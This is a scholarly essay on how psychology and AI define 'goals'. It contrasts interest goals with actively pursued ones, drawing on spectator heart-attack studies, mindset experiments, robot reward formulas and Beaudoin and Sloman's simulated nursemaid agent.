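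She wants the same thing throughout. In July the state came under threat and she saw something she could do about it, and in August both changes reversed. Either change might be enough by itself. For example, a healthy man may take up running when he reads that it prevents heart disease. Schank and Abelson had a separate class, crisis goals, for serious threats to things people want to preserve.

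In these terms, for three years Felix had an interest goal of being free, and it became an active-pursuit goal when his cell door opened.

A replenishment goal can also be an active-pursuit goal or an interest goal. A goal is active-pursuit if the person tries to bring the state about and interest if they don't, while a replenishment goal is one that comes back after it is satisfied. Somebody looking for lunch has a goal that is both replenishment and active-pursuit. A patient who cannot feed himself is hungry again every few hours and waits for a nurse, so his goal is both replenishment and interest. This overlap would be a reason to stop listing replenishment goals beside the other two, though it may not be why they were dropped from the list.

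Active-pursuit and interest goals roughly exclude each other at a given moment, but control comes in degrees. A voter wants a candidate to win, has almost no influence on the result, and votes anyway. By definition, a person *usually* does not pursue an interest goal, so voting every four years is compatible with having one. A campaign volunteer who knocks on doors every weekend clearly has an active-pursuit goal, although her influence on a national result may be nearly as small as the voter's. Effort therefore seems to be a better basis than control for classifying such cases.

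### Evidence from spectators

People can feel strongly about outcomes they cannot influence, such as the result of a World Cup match, so a theory of emotion should not ignore these feelings. Wilbert-Lampen and colleagues (2008), in *Cardiovascular events during World Cup soccer*, had emergency physicians in the Munich area record acute heart problems during the 2006 tournament in Germany. The study compared the tournament period with the weeks just before and after it and with May to July in 2003 and 2005, covering 4,279 patients in total. On days when Germany played, cardiac emergencies were 2.66 times as frequent as in the control periods (95% confidence interval 2.33 to 3.04). The ratio was 3.26 for men and 1.82 for women. The highest rates came in the first two hours after a match began.

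The study can separate the matches that mattered to most people in Munich from the others. The New Republic's *Soccer Increases Heart Attack Risk* reports that the researchers compared the seven days on which Germany played with the tournament's other twenty-four days, allowing for temperature and air pollution. A summary by NEJM Clinician notes no increase during matches without Germany. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sports is a strain on fans’ hearts*, the rate was highest, at four to five times normal, for the quarter-final that Germany won on penalties against Argentina and the semi-final that it lost to Italy. The rate was this high for both a win and a defeat, which suggests that the suspense mattered at least as much as the result.

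This is roughly what one would expect if people in Munich had a strong interest goal that Germany win. The increase occurred on days when Germany played, but not on days with only other teams' matches that month. However, the researchers compared days, not viewers with non-viewers. Many people presumably also drank more, slept less and put off calling a doctor when Germany played, so some of the increase may have had little to do with hope or fear.

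Studies from other countries have had mixed results. Pacific Standard's *Is the World Cup Bad for Your Health?* describes a Swiss study that found 77 per cent more sudden cardiac deaths among men, and 33 per cent more among women, during the 2002 World Cup than in the same period a year earlier. Switzerland had not qualified for that tournament, so fear for the national team can hardly explain the increase. Improbable Research's *Viewing soccer, and heart attacks* (2010) reports an Italian study that found no association between watching football and acute heart problems. The Munich figures are therefore better evidence that such emotions can be strong than of how dangerous they are in general.

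A defender of the action requirement can accept all this but deny that spectators feel powerless. People shout at televisions, wear lucky shirts and refuse to leave the room during a penalty. Perhaps they half believe they are helping. If so, the supporter's goal would satisfy something like the belief reading of the requirement, and her emotions would give no reason to recognise goals without action.

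*Everyday Magical Powers* (Pronin, Wegner and colleagues, 2006) offers some support for this. In one experiment, pairs of students watched a blindfolded man throw a toy basketball at a hoop. He was working for the researchers and could see through the blindfold, so most of his shots went in. Before each shot, one student, the spectator, pictured either the ball going through the net or the man lifting a dumbbell. The other student knew what the spectator had been told to picture. Both then rated the spectator's influence on the man's success from 1 to 7. The average rating was 2.38 when the spectator had pictured the ball going in and 1.63 for the dumbbell.

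The researchers then went to a basketball game between Princeton and Harvard. Before it started, they asked 67 spectators to look at photographs of seven Princeton players and write down either how each could contribute that day or how to recognise him in a crowd. More than half an hour later, the spectators who had thought about contributions felt more responsible for how the team was playing (2.24 versus 1.57 on a scale from 1 to 6). Both groups could make noise in the arena, so that ability does not explain the difference.

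The third of these studies is the best comparison for people like Lena. It surveyed 58 people at Princeton who had just watched the 2005 Super Bowl on a big screen. Those who said they had thought more about the game also felt more responsible for the result (a correlation of 0.40). On a six-point scale of felt responsibility, where 1 meant "not at all", the quarter who had thought about the game least averaged 1.14, and the quarter who had thought about it most averaged 2.48. The correlation was similar for supporters of the losing team (0.44) and the winning team (0.49).

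These feelings of influence are small. An average of 2.48 falls between "very slightly" and "a little bit", whereas on the belief reading the person must think her action is *necessary*. The supporters of the losing team are also awkward for the rival reading, because they felt slightly responsible for a result they did not want, and this does not look like the experience of pursuing a goal. Pronin and colleagues suggest that people infer influence from having had relevant thoughts just before an event, whether or not they wanted it to happen.

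One detail does favour the rival reading. The more the Super Bowl viewers had thought about the game, the more they tended to say that they had *tried* to influence it (0.45), a stronger link than the one with how responsible they felt (0.30). Perhaps some supporters are making some kind of effort as they watch. To find out whether this explains their emotions, researchers would have to measure hope and fear together with felt influence, and see whether people who feel no influence are also calm. The Munich researchers counted heart problems but did not ask about influence, and Pronin's group, which did ask, did not measure its spectators' hopes and fears.

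Even that study would not settle how to define a goal. If people who felt they had no influence were as frightened as everyone else, a defender of the narrow concept could say that wishes also produce strong emotions. If they were calm, a defender of the wide concept could say that people care less about goals they cannot affect, but still have them. The result would show only whether the states people pursue and the states they don't pursue affect their emotions in the same way.

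### Is "interest goal" a new name for desire?

A critic might say that psychology already had words for wanting something without pursuing it. On this view, Lena *desires* or *prefers* that her club stay up, and calling this an interest goal only makes it seem that a definition of "goal" has to cover it. The second edition seems open to this objection, because its definition of goals mentions "desired states" and its index entry for "desire" only refers the reader to "goals".

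"Preference" is the weaker of the two suggestions. In *Affect and Proto-affect in Effective Functioning*, Ortony, Norman and Revelle (2003) class preferences with moods and feelings under affect, which is what an organism feels, and put needs and wants under motivation. A preference is also a comparison. Suppose Lena's club will be relegated whether it loses by one or by five. She prefers losing by one, but the narrower defeat is not a goal of hers.

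The same chapter seems to strengthen the suggestion about desire, because it describes motivation in terms of tendencies to *behave* in certain ways, in particular to attain or avoid certain states. If wants are tendencies to behave, an interest goal that leads to no behaviour is an odd kind of want, and Ortony's classification does not obviously have a place for it. He could reply that the tendency exists but cannot be expressed in behaviour, which would reopen the dispute about the Weather Watchers.

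The best defence of interest goals gives up the word "goal" and concedes that they are desires the person is not pursuing. The theory still adds the claim that these desires belong to the same structure as the goals people do pursue, and that people use the whole structure to evaluate events. Ortony and colleagues describe this structure as a virtual organisation of goals and their interdependencies, much of which people compute only as needed.

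Suppose heavy snow postpones a match for Lena's football club by three days. The club's best striker will be fit by then, which is good for an interest goal of hers, but the snow has also closed the road to her job interview, which is bad for an active-pursuit goal. Lena can tell at once whether she is glad about the snow on the whole, so she must be able to weigh the two goals against each other. Her goals also depend on each other. If the club avoids relegation, she and her father will renew their season tickets, and she has been trying for a year to see more of him. If psychologists counted only the interview and her plans with her father as goals, and classed the club avoiding relegation as something else, they would have to reconnect the two categories to explain her overall reaction to the snow.

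The critic can answer that "desire" already covers both sides of this comparison. On this view, desires are what people weigh, and goals are the desires they are acting on. The snow example is consistent with this, and formal models can do something similar when they reward an agent for outcomes outside its control without calling those outcomes goals. This ends the disagreement about the word, but the claim about the structure can still be tested. The theory implies that when a person starts or stops pursuing a state, as Lena did in July and August, the person's hopes and fears about it should still depend on desirability and likelihood in the same way. If likelihood hardly affected people's fears about things beyond their control, but strongly affected their fears about things they were working on, there would be a good reason to separate interest goals from the others, whatever we called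 them.

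## The case for keeping action in the definition

Lena wanted her football club to survive long before July, but she did not decide to save it until July, when she had to work out how. Her hopes and fears may have followed the same pattern before and after that decision, but her thinking probably changed. A defender of the narrow concept can say that the word "goal" should mark this change.

### Before and after a decision

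The Rubicon model predicts that making a decision changes how people think. According to Achtziger and Gollwitzer, people stop weighing their wishes once they reach a certain level of clarity. That level is higher for important choices and lower when information is hard to get. After that, they need to know when, where and how to act, and wondering whether the goal is worth having would only distract them. The model therefore predicts a *deliberative mindset* before the decision, which is open-minded and impartial, and an *implemental mindset* after it, in which people attend to whatever helps them carry out the goal and ignore much of the rest.

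Gollwitzer (2018) points out in *The Goal Concept* that people do not always deliberate just before they act. Someone who goes back to a half-written letter, for example, is resuming a goal she already has. Not everyone who commits to a goal plans intensively, since people mostly plan when they expect trouble carrying it out.

Heckhausen and Gollwitzer (1987), in *Thought contents and cognitive functioning in motivational versus volitional states of mind*, tested the model on 82 female university students. The students expected a creativity test in which they would make up a story from a set of pictures. Half could choose between plain black-and-white pictures and detailed colour ones, after looking at samples and thinking about which would bring out their creativity. The experimenter assigned pictures to the others. To discourage snap choices, she had first told all the students that they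 had picked the less suitable material in an earlier test.

She then interrupted them, either before or after the choice or assignment, and asked them to write down what they had been thinking over the last 90 seconds. Two raters sorted the thoughts. The table gives the average number per student.

| Thoughts about | Before choosing | After choosing | Before assignment | After assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
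| Which pictures would be better, and how to decide | 3.34 | 0.79 | 1.11 | 0.84 |
| How to write the story | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| Anything else | 1.30 | 2.57 | 3.21 | 3.60 |

Deliberation fell by about three quarters once the students had chosen. Thoughts about writing the story became more common but were still rare, and the students' minds mostly wandered. Heckhausen and Gollwitzer suggest that the task needed little planning, since the students had not yet seen the pictures they would have to use.

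Students given their pictures thought about the story roughly as often as those who had chosen them. Heckhausen and Gollwitzer conclude that people enter the second state of mind when they feel called upon to carry out a goal, whoever chose it. This supports the action requirement, because it suggests that expecting to have to act changes people's thinking even if they did not make the decision.

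Heckhausen and Gollwitzer's second experiment tested memory. Sixty-four women heard lists of unrelated nouns and wrote them down in order, once at the start and again during the interruption. Those who were about to choose improved from 5.13 words to 5.63, while those who had just chosen stayed at about 5.2. A control group interrupted much earlier did not improve either. Heckhausen and Gollwitzer interpret this as greater openness to new information before a decision. In a further study, people about to choose did no better than others at simple arithmetic, which suggests that greater alertness does not explain the result. The gain was half a word in a group of sixteen, so it would be weak evidence without later support.

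Later experiments gave the model some support. Gollwitzer et al. (1990), in *Deliberative and implemental mind sets*, found that people who had not yet decided recalled more deliberative thoughts than thoughts about carrying something out, and that people who had decided showed the reverse. In another of their studies, which Achtziger and Gollwitzer describe, people finished incomplete fairy tales. Those who had just been planning a project of their own more often made the characters plan how to reach a goal. Other experiments found that people in a deliberative mindset were better at recognising information they had come across incidentally and spent longer looking at the backgrounds of pictures. Gollwitzer co-wrote most of this work, although Puca and Schmalt (2001) also found the difference in thoughts. When Achtziger and Gollwitzer reviewed the field in 2018, nobody had yet tested the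 model's predictions about the mindsets for acting and for evaluating the outcome.

Someone who prefers the wide concept can accept all these results, which show that committed people think differently from uncommitted people, and treat commitment as a *status* that a goal may have or lack. On this view, Lena had one goal throughout, and its status changed in July and again in August. *Turning Fantasies About Positive and Negative Futures into Self-Improvement Goals* (Oettingen, Mayer and colleagues, 2005) examined how goals acquire this status. When people contrasted a fantasy about the future with the reality standing in its way, their commitment came to depend closely on how likely they thought success was. The future they had in mind could stay the same while their commitment to it rose or fell.

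The 1987 experiment also fits this view better than it first appears to. Heckhausen and Gollwitzer point out that their students were choosing between two sets of pictures, which were means rather than goals. Presumably the students wanted to write a creative story both before and after they chose. If so, their thinking changed a great deal while their goal stayed the same, which means a change in thinking alone cannot show that someone has acquired a new goal.

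Heckhausen's 1977 work on motivation offers an even simpler way to describe a case like Hannah's. According to Gollwitzer, Kappes and Oettingen (2011), it included the expectation that the situation will produce the desired outcome by itself. When Ivan calls through the wall, that expectation rises for Hannah. She still desires the same outcome, and we can describe the change without saying that she has lost a goal.

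A defender of the narrow definition might reply that status alone now determines what counts as a goal, so we may as well reserve "goal" for the status. That theory would still need something else to explain why Hannah keeps checking her inbox.

### Fantasies and expectations

There would be a stronger reason to keep wishes and goals apart if wanting something without committing to it made people less likely to pursue it. Oettingen and Mayer's *The Motivating Function of Thinking About the Future* (2002) might seem to show this. It distinguishes an *expectation*, which is a judgement of how likely a desired event is, from a *fantasy*, which is an image of the event that comes up in the stream of thought. A student may think she has a poor chance of getting a job and still enjoy picturing her first day at work.

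They followed four groups of people who faced something difficult. Job seekers reported how often they had positive and negative thoughts about starting work. The other groups finished short stories in their imagination and rated how positive or negative their thoughts had been. For example, a student with a crush on someone would imagine that person coming into a classroom and looking for a seat. The last two columns of the table show how each kind of thinking correlates with success when the other is held constant, so the fantasy column compares people with similar expectations.

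| Group | Measure of success | Followed for | Positive expectations | Positive fantasies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 male students finishing their degrees in Munich | Number of job offers | 2 years | 0.41 | −0.39 |
| 77 American students with a crush | Starting a relationship | About 5 months | 0.55 | −0.23 |
| 117 American psychology students | Improvement in course grade | 6 weeks | 0.21 | −0.16 |
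| 51 patients having a hip replaced | Movement of the hip joint | 2 weeks | 0.27 | −0.43 |

People who expected success tended to have more of it, while people with more positive fantasies tended to have less. Job seekers with more positive fantasies also sent out fewer applications (−0.40), and psychology students with such fantasies studied less (−0.25). Oettingen and Mayer argue that this is because a pleasant fantasy lets people enjoy the success in advance and hides the work it would take. A patient who pictures herself strolling to the hospital shop has no reason to think about how she will open the door while holding a cane.

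The hip study is the most convincing of the four. Physical therapists judged the patients' recovery, and the link with fantasies remained after Oettingen and Mayer adjusted for sex, weight and the condition of the hip before surgery. The job study lost more than half of its 83 students before the follow-up. In the studies of romance and grades, the correlation between fantasies and outcomes was only −0.10 before the adjustment for expectations. All four studies are correlational, so something else about people who have positive fantasies could explain part of the result.

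Later work from Oettingen's group points the same way. In a study of 148 college students by Oettingen, Mayer and Portnow (2016), more positive fantasies predicted lower grades, which in turn predicted symptoms of depression two months later, as PsyPost's *Positive fantasies about the future predict symptoms of depression* reports. Oettingen and Reininger (2016) limit the harm to wishes that are hard to fulfil, so imagining how a piece of cake will taste does not hinder reaching for it.

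These studies examine how people think about what they want, and do not compare wishes with goals. Oettingen and Mayer also asked the first three groups how important the outcome was to them, and the answers had almost no correlation with how positive their fantasies were (between −0.01 and −0.03). People with more positive fantasies therefore wanted the outcome about as much as others did. Expecting an outcome also differs from being committed to it. Students who thought a relationship likely were hardly more inclined than others to confess their feelings (0.11), perhaps because they expected the other person to make the first move.

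The studies also covered only outcomes that people could work toward. If positive fantasies do harm by reducing effort, they should do no harm when effort can't affect the outcome. If Lena spends the week before a match picturing her club's winning goal, the club is no more likely to lose.

### Comparing a goal with the effect of an action

Another argument for the action requirement comes from robotics. In *Where do goals come from?*, Rolf and Asada (2014) ask how a robot that starts with no goals could develop some. They define a goal as a set of world states that an agent, in a certain situation, desires to achieve through its own action. The definition refers to a *set* of states because most details do not matter. A robot that wants its hand at a cup reaches its goal when the hand is there, whatever the temperature of the room. Rolf and Asada exclude the wish for a sunny day because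 the agent cannot achieve it by acting. They also exclude general improvement, such as getting more reward, because it specifies nothing in particular to achieve.

They include action in the definition because an agent has to compare its goal with the effect of what it did. A robot reaching for a cup, for example, must find its own hand in the camera image, which roboticists call self-detection, and measure how far the hand is from the cup. They therefore hold that an agent cannot learn goals separately from learning to detect its own effects.

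They express this in a formula for the reward an agent receives. In slightly simplified notation, it is

*r*(*c*, *a*) = −‖*h*(*c*) − *f*(*a*)‖² + *u*(*c*) + *v*(*a*)

Here *c* is the context, or the agent's situation, and *a* is its action. The function *h* picks out a goal from the context, such as the position of the cup, and *f* gives the effect of the action, such as the position of the hand. The first term is zero when the effect matches the goal and becomes more negative as the gap between them grows. The term *v*(*a*) covers the drawbacks or benefits of the action itself, and *u*(*c*) covers whatever depends only on the context.

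Suppose the cup is 30 centimetres away and the robot's hand stops at 28. The gap is 2, so the first term is −4. The robot also receives 5 on sunny days and 0 on rainy ones, and its actions carry no penalty. Its total reward is therefore 1 on a sunny day and −4 on a rainy one. If its hand had reached the cup, the total would have been 5 or 0. Reaching the cup is worth 4 more than stopping short in either case, so the weather has no effect on what the robot should do.

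This gives the defender of the narrow concept a good reason to treat the cup and the sunshine differently. From a reward of −4, the robot can learn only that something went wrong, but from the goal it can learn that it should have reached two centimetres further. Rolf and Asada call this directional information, and it makes learning easier. The robot can't use the difference between a sunny day and a rainy one to correct its arm movements, because those movements don't affect the weather.

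An agent can meet the requirement with little action of its own. In one of Rolf and Asada's examples, an agent can pursue the goal of having a sandwich by asking somebody to make one. Someone else does nearly all the work, but the agent still checks whether it has a sandwich. Hannah would likewise meet the requirement if she had asked Ivan to send the report, but not if she had only overheard that he was sending it.

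The best argument for keeping action in the definition is that Rolf and Asada want to explain how agents learn to *control* things. They apply their method to recommending news articles to readers and to how an infant or robot might learn to reach for objects. In both cases, a state that no action affects is useless as a target. Their idea that one processing system can have only one active goal at a time also makes sense for directing an arm, but it would be an odd limit on what a person can want.

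Their own formula includes a term, *u*(*c*), for states that the agent values but cannot affect. For example, a robot might receive 0 when a lamp is on and −1 when it is off. At first only the caretaker can work the lamp, so the lamp is part of the context and its value belongs in *u*(*c*). Then an engineer connects the robot to the switch. The robot can now turn the lamp on, so the lamp's value moves to the first term, with "on" as the goal, even though the reward for each state of the lamp is the same as before.

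On Rolf and Asada's definition, the robot acquired a goal when the engineer connected the switch. This is the right description for someone designing the robot's learning system, because there is now something to learn. But it leaves out that the robot already did better when the lamp was on. A wide concept of a goal can include both that fact and the robot's new control of the lamp.

Comparison by itself does not require action either. Lena can compare the league table with the one she was hoping for, and be pleased or disappointed accordingly. She has to compare her goal with the effects of her own actions only if she is trying to improve those actions.

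### Control of behaviour

People outside robotics also use goals to explain what others do. If we hear that Hannah has the goal of getting the report to the client, we expect her to send it. If she can have goals that she may never act on, we seem to learn much less from hearing about them.

In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) describe a goal as a mental state that directs behaviour toward what is likely to achieve it. Someone with the goal of running the Boston marathon, for example, trains, eats well and turns up on the day. Desires differ from goals because they "may not affect behavior", and habits differ because they may not be rational. If an experimenter moves a rat's water and the rat keeps going to the old place, it is probably following a habit.

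Gollwitzer uses goals to explain why people sometimes boast about being good at something just after finding out that they are not. The boast is puzzling if they are describing how they see themselves, but it makes sense if they have a goal, such as *being* a great father, and are making up for falling short of it. The theory also predicts that people will try less after success. In an experiment by Longoni, Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2014), people who wanted to be "green" recycled less after praise for their green purchases than after criticism of them, apparently because the praise brought them closer to feeling that the goal was complete.

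These examples show that pursued goals explain a good deal, which is consistent with the wide concept, but they do not show that states people cannot pursue are of a different kind. Abel and Ho say in a footnote that they are giving only properties that motivate most formal accounts, not necessary and sufficient conditions for being a goal. The phrase "may not" is also too weak for a definition. A desire can affect behaviour, and a goal can fail to affect it for years, as when someone who intends to write a novel never finds a free month.

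Abel and Ho's other main property, that goals are *compositional*, does not depend on action in the same way. Goals combine with each other and with knowledge. Someone who wants to run the marathon and to avoid injury can form the goal of running it without injury, and will start stretching if she learns that stretching helps. Abel and Ho point out that combining goals is different from combining behaviours. A rat that averages its best routes to two pieces of cheese may reach neither, but if it combines the two goals first, it can plan a route to both.

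Lena's wants combine in much the same way. She wants her club to stay up and its young striker not to get hurt, so she wants it to stay up without his getting hurt. If she learns halfway through the match that a defeat for another club would also save hers, she starts hoping for that defeat, although she has never cared about the other club. The new information changes what she hopes for and which scores she checks, whereas in the runner's case it changes her training. Something with the structure of a goal can therefore affect what a person hopes for and does without controlling any action aimed at achieving it.

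The complaint about prediction also applies to the narrow concept. To predict that Hannah will send the report, we need to know what she believes about Ivan, whether she has her laptop, and what else she has to do before five. If we know only that she wants the client to have it, we also need to know whether she is committed to acting, but we can state that fact separately if we use a wide concept.

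### Do goals cause behaviour at all?

The argument from behaviour depends on the assumption that goals cause what people do. Murayama and Jach (2024), in *A critique of motivation constructs to explain higher-order behavior*, doubt that many of the motives in psychology cause behaviour. Their main example is the "need for competence", which psychologists have used to explain why people explore, persist at learning and look for positive feedback. Saying that people explore because they need to feel competent does not explain what this need is or how it leads them to explore. Murayama and Jach call this the black-box problem.

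As an alternative, they describe a system that detects a gap in its knowledge, estimates how rewarding filling it would be, and looks for the information if the estimate is high enough. Finding the information is rewarding and reveals more gaps, so the system keeps searching. It behaves as if it had a need for competence, but no part of it represents such a need. On their view, people see regularities like this in their own behaviour and experience and call them "motivation". The term can still be useful for prediction, even if it does not refer to a cause.

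They mainly criticise constructs that are meant to explain what *energises* behaviour, such as needs and motives. They are less concerned with what directs behaviour, a category in which they include goals and values. They also say that the problem gets worse as a construct covers a wider range of behaviour. The need for competence is supposed to explain both a monkey solving a puzzle and a person studying for years, while Hannah's goal of getting one report to one client explains only what she does for part of an afternoon. The criticism therefore applies less to specific goals like hers, whichever concept of goal we use.

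The doubt still affects the two concepts differently. It does more to weaken the argument from behaviour, which separates goals from desires by what they cause. If "goal" and "desire" both name regularities, the argument has only sorted those regularities into two groups. But the wide concept uses goals to explain attention and emotion as well as action, and a construct that covers more is more likely to be a black box.

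In both cases, the remedy is to describe the process. Suppose Hannah's mind stores a description of the client having the report, checks it against her inbox, and makes her more anxious as five o'clock approaches. Her mind starts a plan to send the report only if it predicts that nobody else will. In such a mind, the action requirement would describe the condition for one step, planning, while the same stored description would also guide her attention and feelings. If a mind instead kept the states it plans to bring about and the states it merely hopes for in separate systems, the narrow concept would match a real division. We cannot tell from the 1987 experiments which design is closer to the human one, because everyone in them expected to write a story.

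## A goal as a motivational attitude toward a state

From 1991 a group at the University of Birmingham tried to design a mind in which a goal could guide attention and feeling as well as plans. They began by asking what a complete agent would need to cope with a changing world. The philosopher Aaron Sloman had been writing about motives in people and machines since the 1970s, and Luc Beaudoin wrote his doctoral thesis, *Goal Processing in Autonomous Agents* (1994), as part of the project. Wright, Sloman and Beaudoin argue in *Towards a Design-Based Analysis of Emotional Episodes* (1996) that designs for working systems, even on paper, can clarify old explanatory concepts, such as "goal", as well as generate new ones.

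Beaudoin, Pudło and Hyniewska (2020), in *Mental Perturbance*, rely on the thesis for their account of goals. Its central idea is that a motive, which for them is the same thing as a goal, specifies or implies a state toward which the agent has a motivational attitude. Their examples are to make the state true, to make it false, and to make it true faster. Anna has the first attitude toward the office door being shut, Ben has the second, and Chris has none.

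"Make true faster" is the least familiar of the three. Someone waiting for a slow upload may be sure it will finish and still want it to finish sooner. The formula ◇*p*, "eventually *p*", can't express this, because an upload that takes all night satisfies it just as well as one that takes a minute. A goal's content can include a deadline, as in "the client has the report by five", but "the sooner the better" compares many possible arrival times, so it is easier to treat as part of the attitude.

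Beaudoin and colleagues place motives in a larger class, *motivators*. These are dispositional control states that include a positive or negative evaluation of something. They tend to distract the agent's executive processes, such as deliberating and planning, and they produce explicit motives, which in turn tend to influence behaviour. A control state is an inner state that regulates what a system does. A very simple example is the setting on a thermostat. If the dial is at 20 degrees and the room is at 22, the boiler stays off, but it would start if the room cooled below 20. We learn the setting from what the thermostat does, or would do, at different temperatures.

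On this view, a goal is an attitude that connects a person with a state, and pursuit is only one of its possible results. The state need not be an end, since an agent can want it never to occur. *A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing* (Beaudoin and Sloman, 1991) approvingly cites the 1985 chapter's point that a motivator can be about an action, its outcome, or a consequence of that outcome.

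They disagree with theorists, including Heckhausen and Kuhl, who assume that motives vary only along dimensions that numbers can represent. Their counterexample is an administrator who will not tolerate irrelevant discrimination and opposes any proposal that involves it. He acts on a fact about the proposal, and assigning his norm an enormous number does not help explain his action. They also doubt that one scale could rank a goal that serves someone's health against a goal that serves her friendships. A common scale would make her ranking transitive, and they think people's rankings are not. Someone might prefer a run to dinner with friends, dinner to an evening's work, and work to the run. No fixed scale allows this, but a scale whose values changed with the person's mood would, so the argument is weaker against numbers that vary with the situation.

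### What else a goal can carry

A content and an attitude are enough to define a goal, but an agent with many goals and limited time needs to know other properties of each one. Most of these properties do not depend on whether the agent is acting on the goal.

A goal has non-derivative *importance* if it matters to the agent in itself, and derivative importance if it is a means to something else that is important. Beaudoin and Sloman point out that a means to a very important end may itself be unimportant if there are other ways to reach the end. When Hannah heard that Ivan was sending the report, her goal of *sending* it lost most of its importance because there was now another way for the client to get it, but the client's *having* it was as important as before.

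*Urgency* relates a goal to time. Terminal urgency is the time left before it is too late to achieve the goal. At a quarter to five, the goal of catching the five o'clock train has a terminal urgency of fifteen minutes. Gradual urgency is how much worse the result gets with delay, as when a student loses five points for each day a paper is late. Urgency does not always rise steadily. For example, someone who misses the season for planting seeds can wait for the next one. A goal can be urgent even when the agent who has it is not the one acting. With two minutes left to play, Lena's goal that her club stay up has a terminal urgency of two minutes, though she is only watching.

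*Insistence* is a goal's power to attract attention. In Sloman's theory, a fast and fallible process estimates how important and urgent a new goal is, and a filter blocks the goal if this estimate is below a threshold. The estimate has to be rough because a careful one would use the resources that the filter protects. The threshold rises when the agent is busy with something serious. Beaudoin and colleagues give the example of a hungry agent that detects a rare source of energy while it is under attack. This triggers a goal to approach the source, but the agent may not notice the goal until the attack is over.

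A goal can also come with *beliefs* about its state, including whether the state already holds, whether it will come about anyway, whether the agent can affect it, and what attaining it would cost. Beaudoin and Sloman define an opportunity as a situation that reduces the cost of attaining a goal, as the unlocked door did for Felix.

The *commitment status* of a goal is what the agent has decided about it. An agent cannot pursue everything, so it adopts some goals as intentions and rejects or postpones others. It may reconsider a rejected goal if the situation changes. Suspension, as Harland and colleagues describe it, is one such status. Finally, a goal can have a complete *plan*, a plan for only the first few steps, or no plan.

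A motive can have one of these properties without another. For example, a trivial worry may be insistent, while a pension may be important without ever being insistent. In Sloman's theory, a motive can even keep diverting attention after the agent has carefully considered and rejected it, because the filter works too fast to take that decision into account.

### Three goals in a nursery

Beaudoin and Sloman proposed to test these ideas in a simulated nursery. Robot babies wander through several areas, where they may fall into ditches, run out of battery, get sick or injure one another. Simple robots called nannies watch them and carry them around. The agent under study, the "nursemaid", is a machine outside the nursery that receives the nannies' reports and sends them commands. Like a person, it has several independent concerns, incomplete knowledge and too little time.

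A report has an intensity, a sender and a description of the problem, such as that baby Bi has a low charge. The description gives a fact but doesn't include anyone's attitude toward it. The nursemaid turns the description into a goal by having the attitude that the fact should be made false. The intensity is the basis for the goal's insistence.

In one scenario, the nursemaid notices at time 12 that area 2 holds four babies, one more than is safe, and gives this an intensity of 3. At time 14, a nanny reports Bi's low charge with an intensity of 4. The nursemaid first deals with the crowding by having a nanny carry one baby to area 1. It has just turned to Bi when, at time 16, it infers that an older baby, Bc, has disappeared, which has an intensity of 5. It asks every nanny for a view of its area and goes back to planning for Bi while it waits. Baby Ba's charge is also low, but the nursemaid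 is not paying attention to it.

The nursemaid is pursuing the goal about Bi. For an example of a goal that somebody else is handling, we have to add a second nursemaid to the story, because Beaudoin and Sloman treat the nannies as part of the first nursemaid's own senses and limbs. Suppose the second nursemaid has its own nannies and has already begun to clear area 2. As an example of a goal that nobody can achieve, Beaudoin and Sloman mention saving a baby who has just died.

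The table gives a record for each. The first two insistence values and the plan for Bi come from the scenario, and the other entries are one reasonable way to complete the table.

| Property | Recharging Bi | Relieving the crowding in area 2 | Saving the dead baby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Bi's charge is low | Area 2 holds more than three babies | The baby is alive |
| Attitude | Make false | Make false | Make true |
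| Belief | True, and the nursemaid can change it | True, but the other nursemaid will change it | False, and nothing can change it |
| Importance | High | High | High |
| Urgency | Terminal, until the battery runs out | Gradual, since fights become likelier | None, since it is too late |
| Insistence | 4 | 3 | Low in a well-designed machine, perhaps very high in a person |
| Commitment status | Adopted | Left to the other nursemaid | Dropped |
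| Plan | One nanny takes Bi to the recharge point in area 4, and another moves a baby out to make room | None | Deleted |

On the narrow concept, only the first column describes a goal, but a programmer would have a practical reason to keep the second record as well. The nursemaid keeps monitoring the nursery, so it will keep detecting that area 2 is overcrowded until the area is clear. Beaudoin and Sloman want it to track the status of goals it has already processed, because the same signal may arrive many times while a solution is under way. The record lets the nursemaid leave the matter alone without working out each time whether the crowding needs a response, and take over quickly if the second nursemaid's nanny breaks down halfway.

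The record about the dead baby is less useful. Beaudoin and Sloman say that when the baby dies, the agent should consider dropping its intention to save the baby, along with the actions that served that goal. It needs something like an index of which actions serve which goals, because a nanny may still be on its way to the baby with orders that no longer make sense. The death also creates a new goal of having a nanny take the corpse to the departure point, because a corpse makes nearby babies more likely to fall ill. After that, the agent might as well delete the old record.

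People don't seem able to do this. Beaudoin and colleagues treat grief as a case of *perturbance*, a state in which motivators tend to disrupt deliberation even if the person tries to stop them. A human carer who had lost a child in the nursery would know that nothing could be done and would have no plan, yet the thought of the child being alive might interrupt everything else for months. In the record, this can be a goal with no commitment and very high insistence. A theory in which agents delete every goal as soon as they give up on it would need another explanation for the interruptions.

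### Wishes, interest goals and intentions

*Computational Modelling Of Motive-Management Processes* (Sloman, Beaudouin and Wright, 1994) lists goals, desires, preferences and intentions among the motivators that a mind has to cope with at once, all at different stages of processing. The next table arranges the terms from earlier sections in a similar way. In each row, the agent wants some state to hold, and only the other properties differ.

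| Usual name | Belief about the agent's influence | Commitment status | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wish, in the Rubicon model | Unsettled, or still under consideration | Undecided | None |
| Interest goal | Little or none | Not adopted | Usually none |
| Active-pursuit goal | Enough to be worth trying | Adopted | Under way |
| Intention | Enough to be worth trying | Adopted | May be waiting for its time, or still unmade |

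The last two rows overlap because someone who is pursuing a goal usually intends to pursue it, but "intention" refers to the commitment and "active-pursuit goal" refers to the pursuit.

In Lena's record, the threat to her football club changed the goal's urgency, her belief about her influence, her commitment status and her plan, but not the goal's content or her attitude toward it.

The mother in the first section has an important and insistent goal that her son pass. She usually has no plan for it, because she believes the result depends on him. This describes her attitude more fully than either "wish" or "goal" does alone.

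### How beliefs turn a goal into an intention

*The Role of Beliefs in Goal Dynamics* (Castelfranchi and Paglieri, 2007) treats an intention as a goal that has passed through several stages. At each stage, the agent's beliefs determine whether the goal goes further. An active goal can stop early because the agent believes that the desired state already holds, that it is impossible, or that it will come about without the agent's help. Beliefs about costs and conflicts then affect which of the remaining goals the agent chooses. To carry out a chosen goal, the agent also needs beliefs about the means and its ability to use them.

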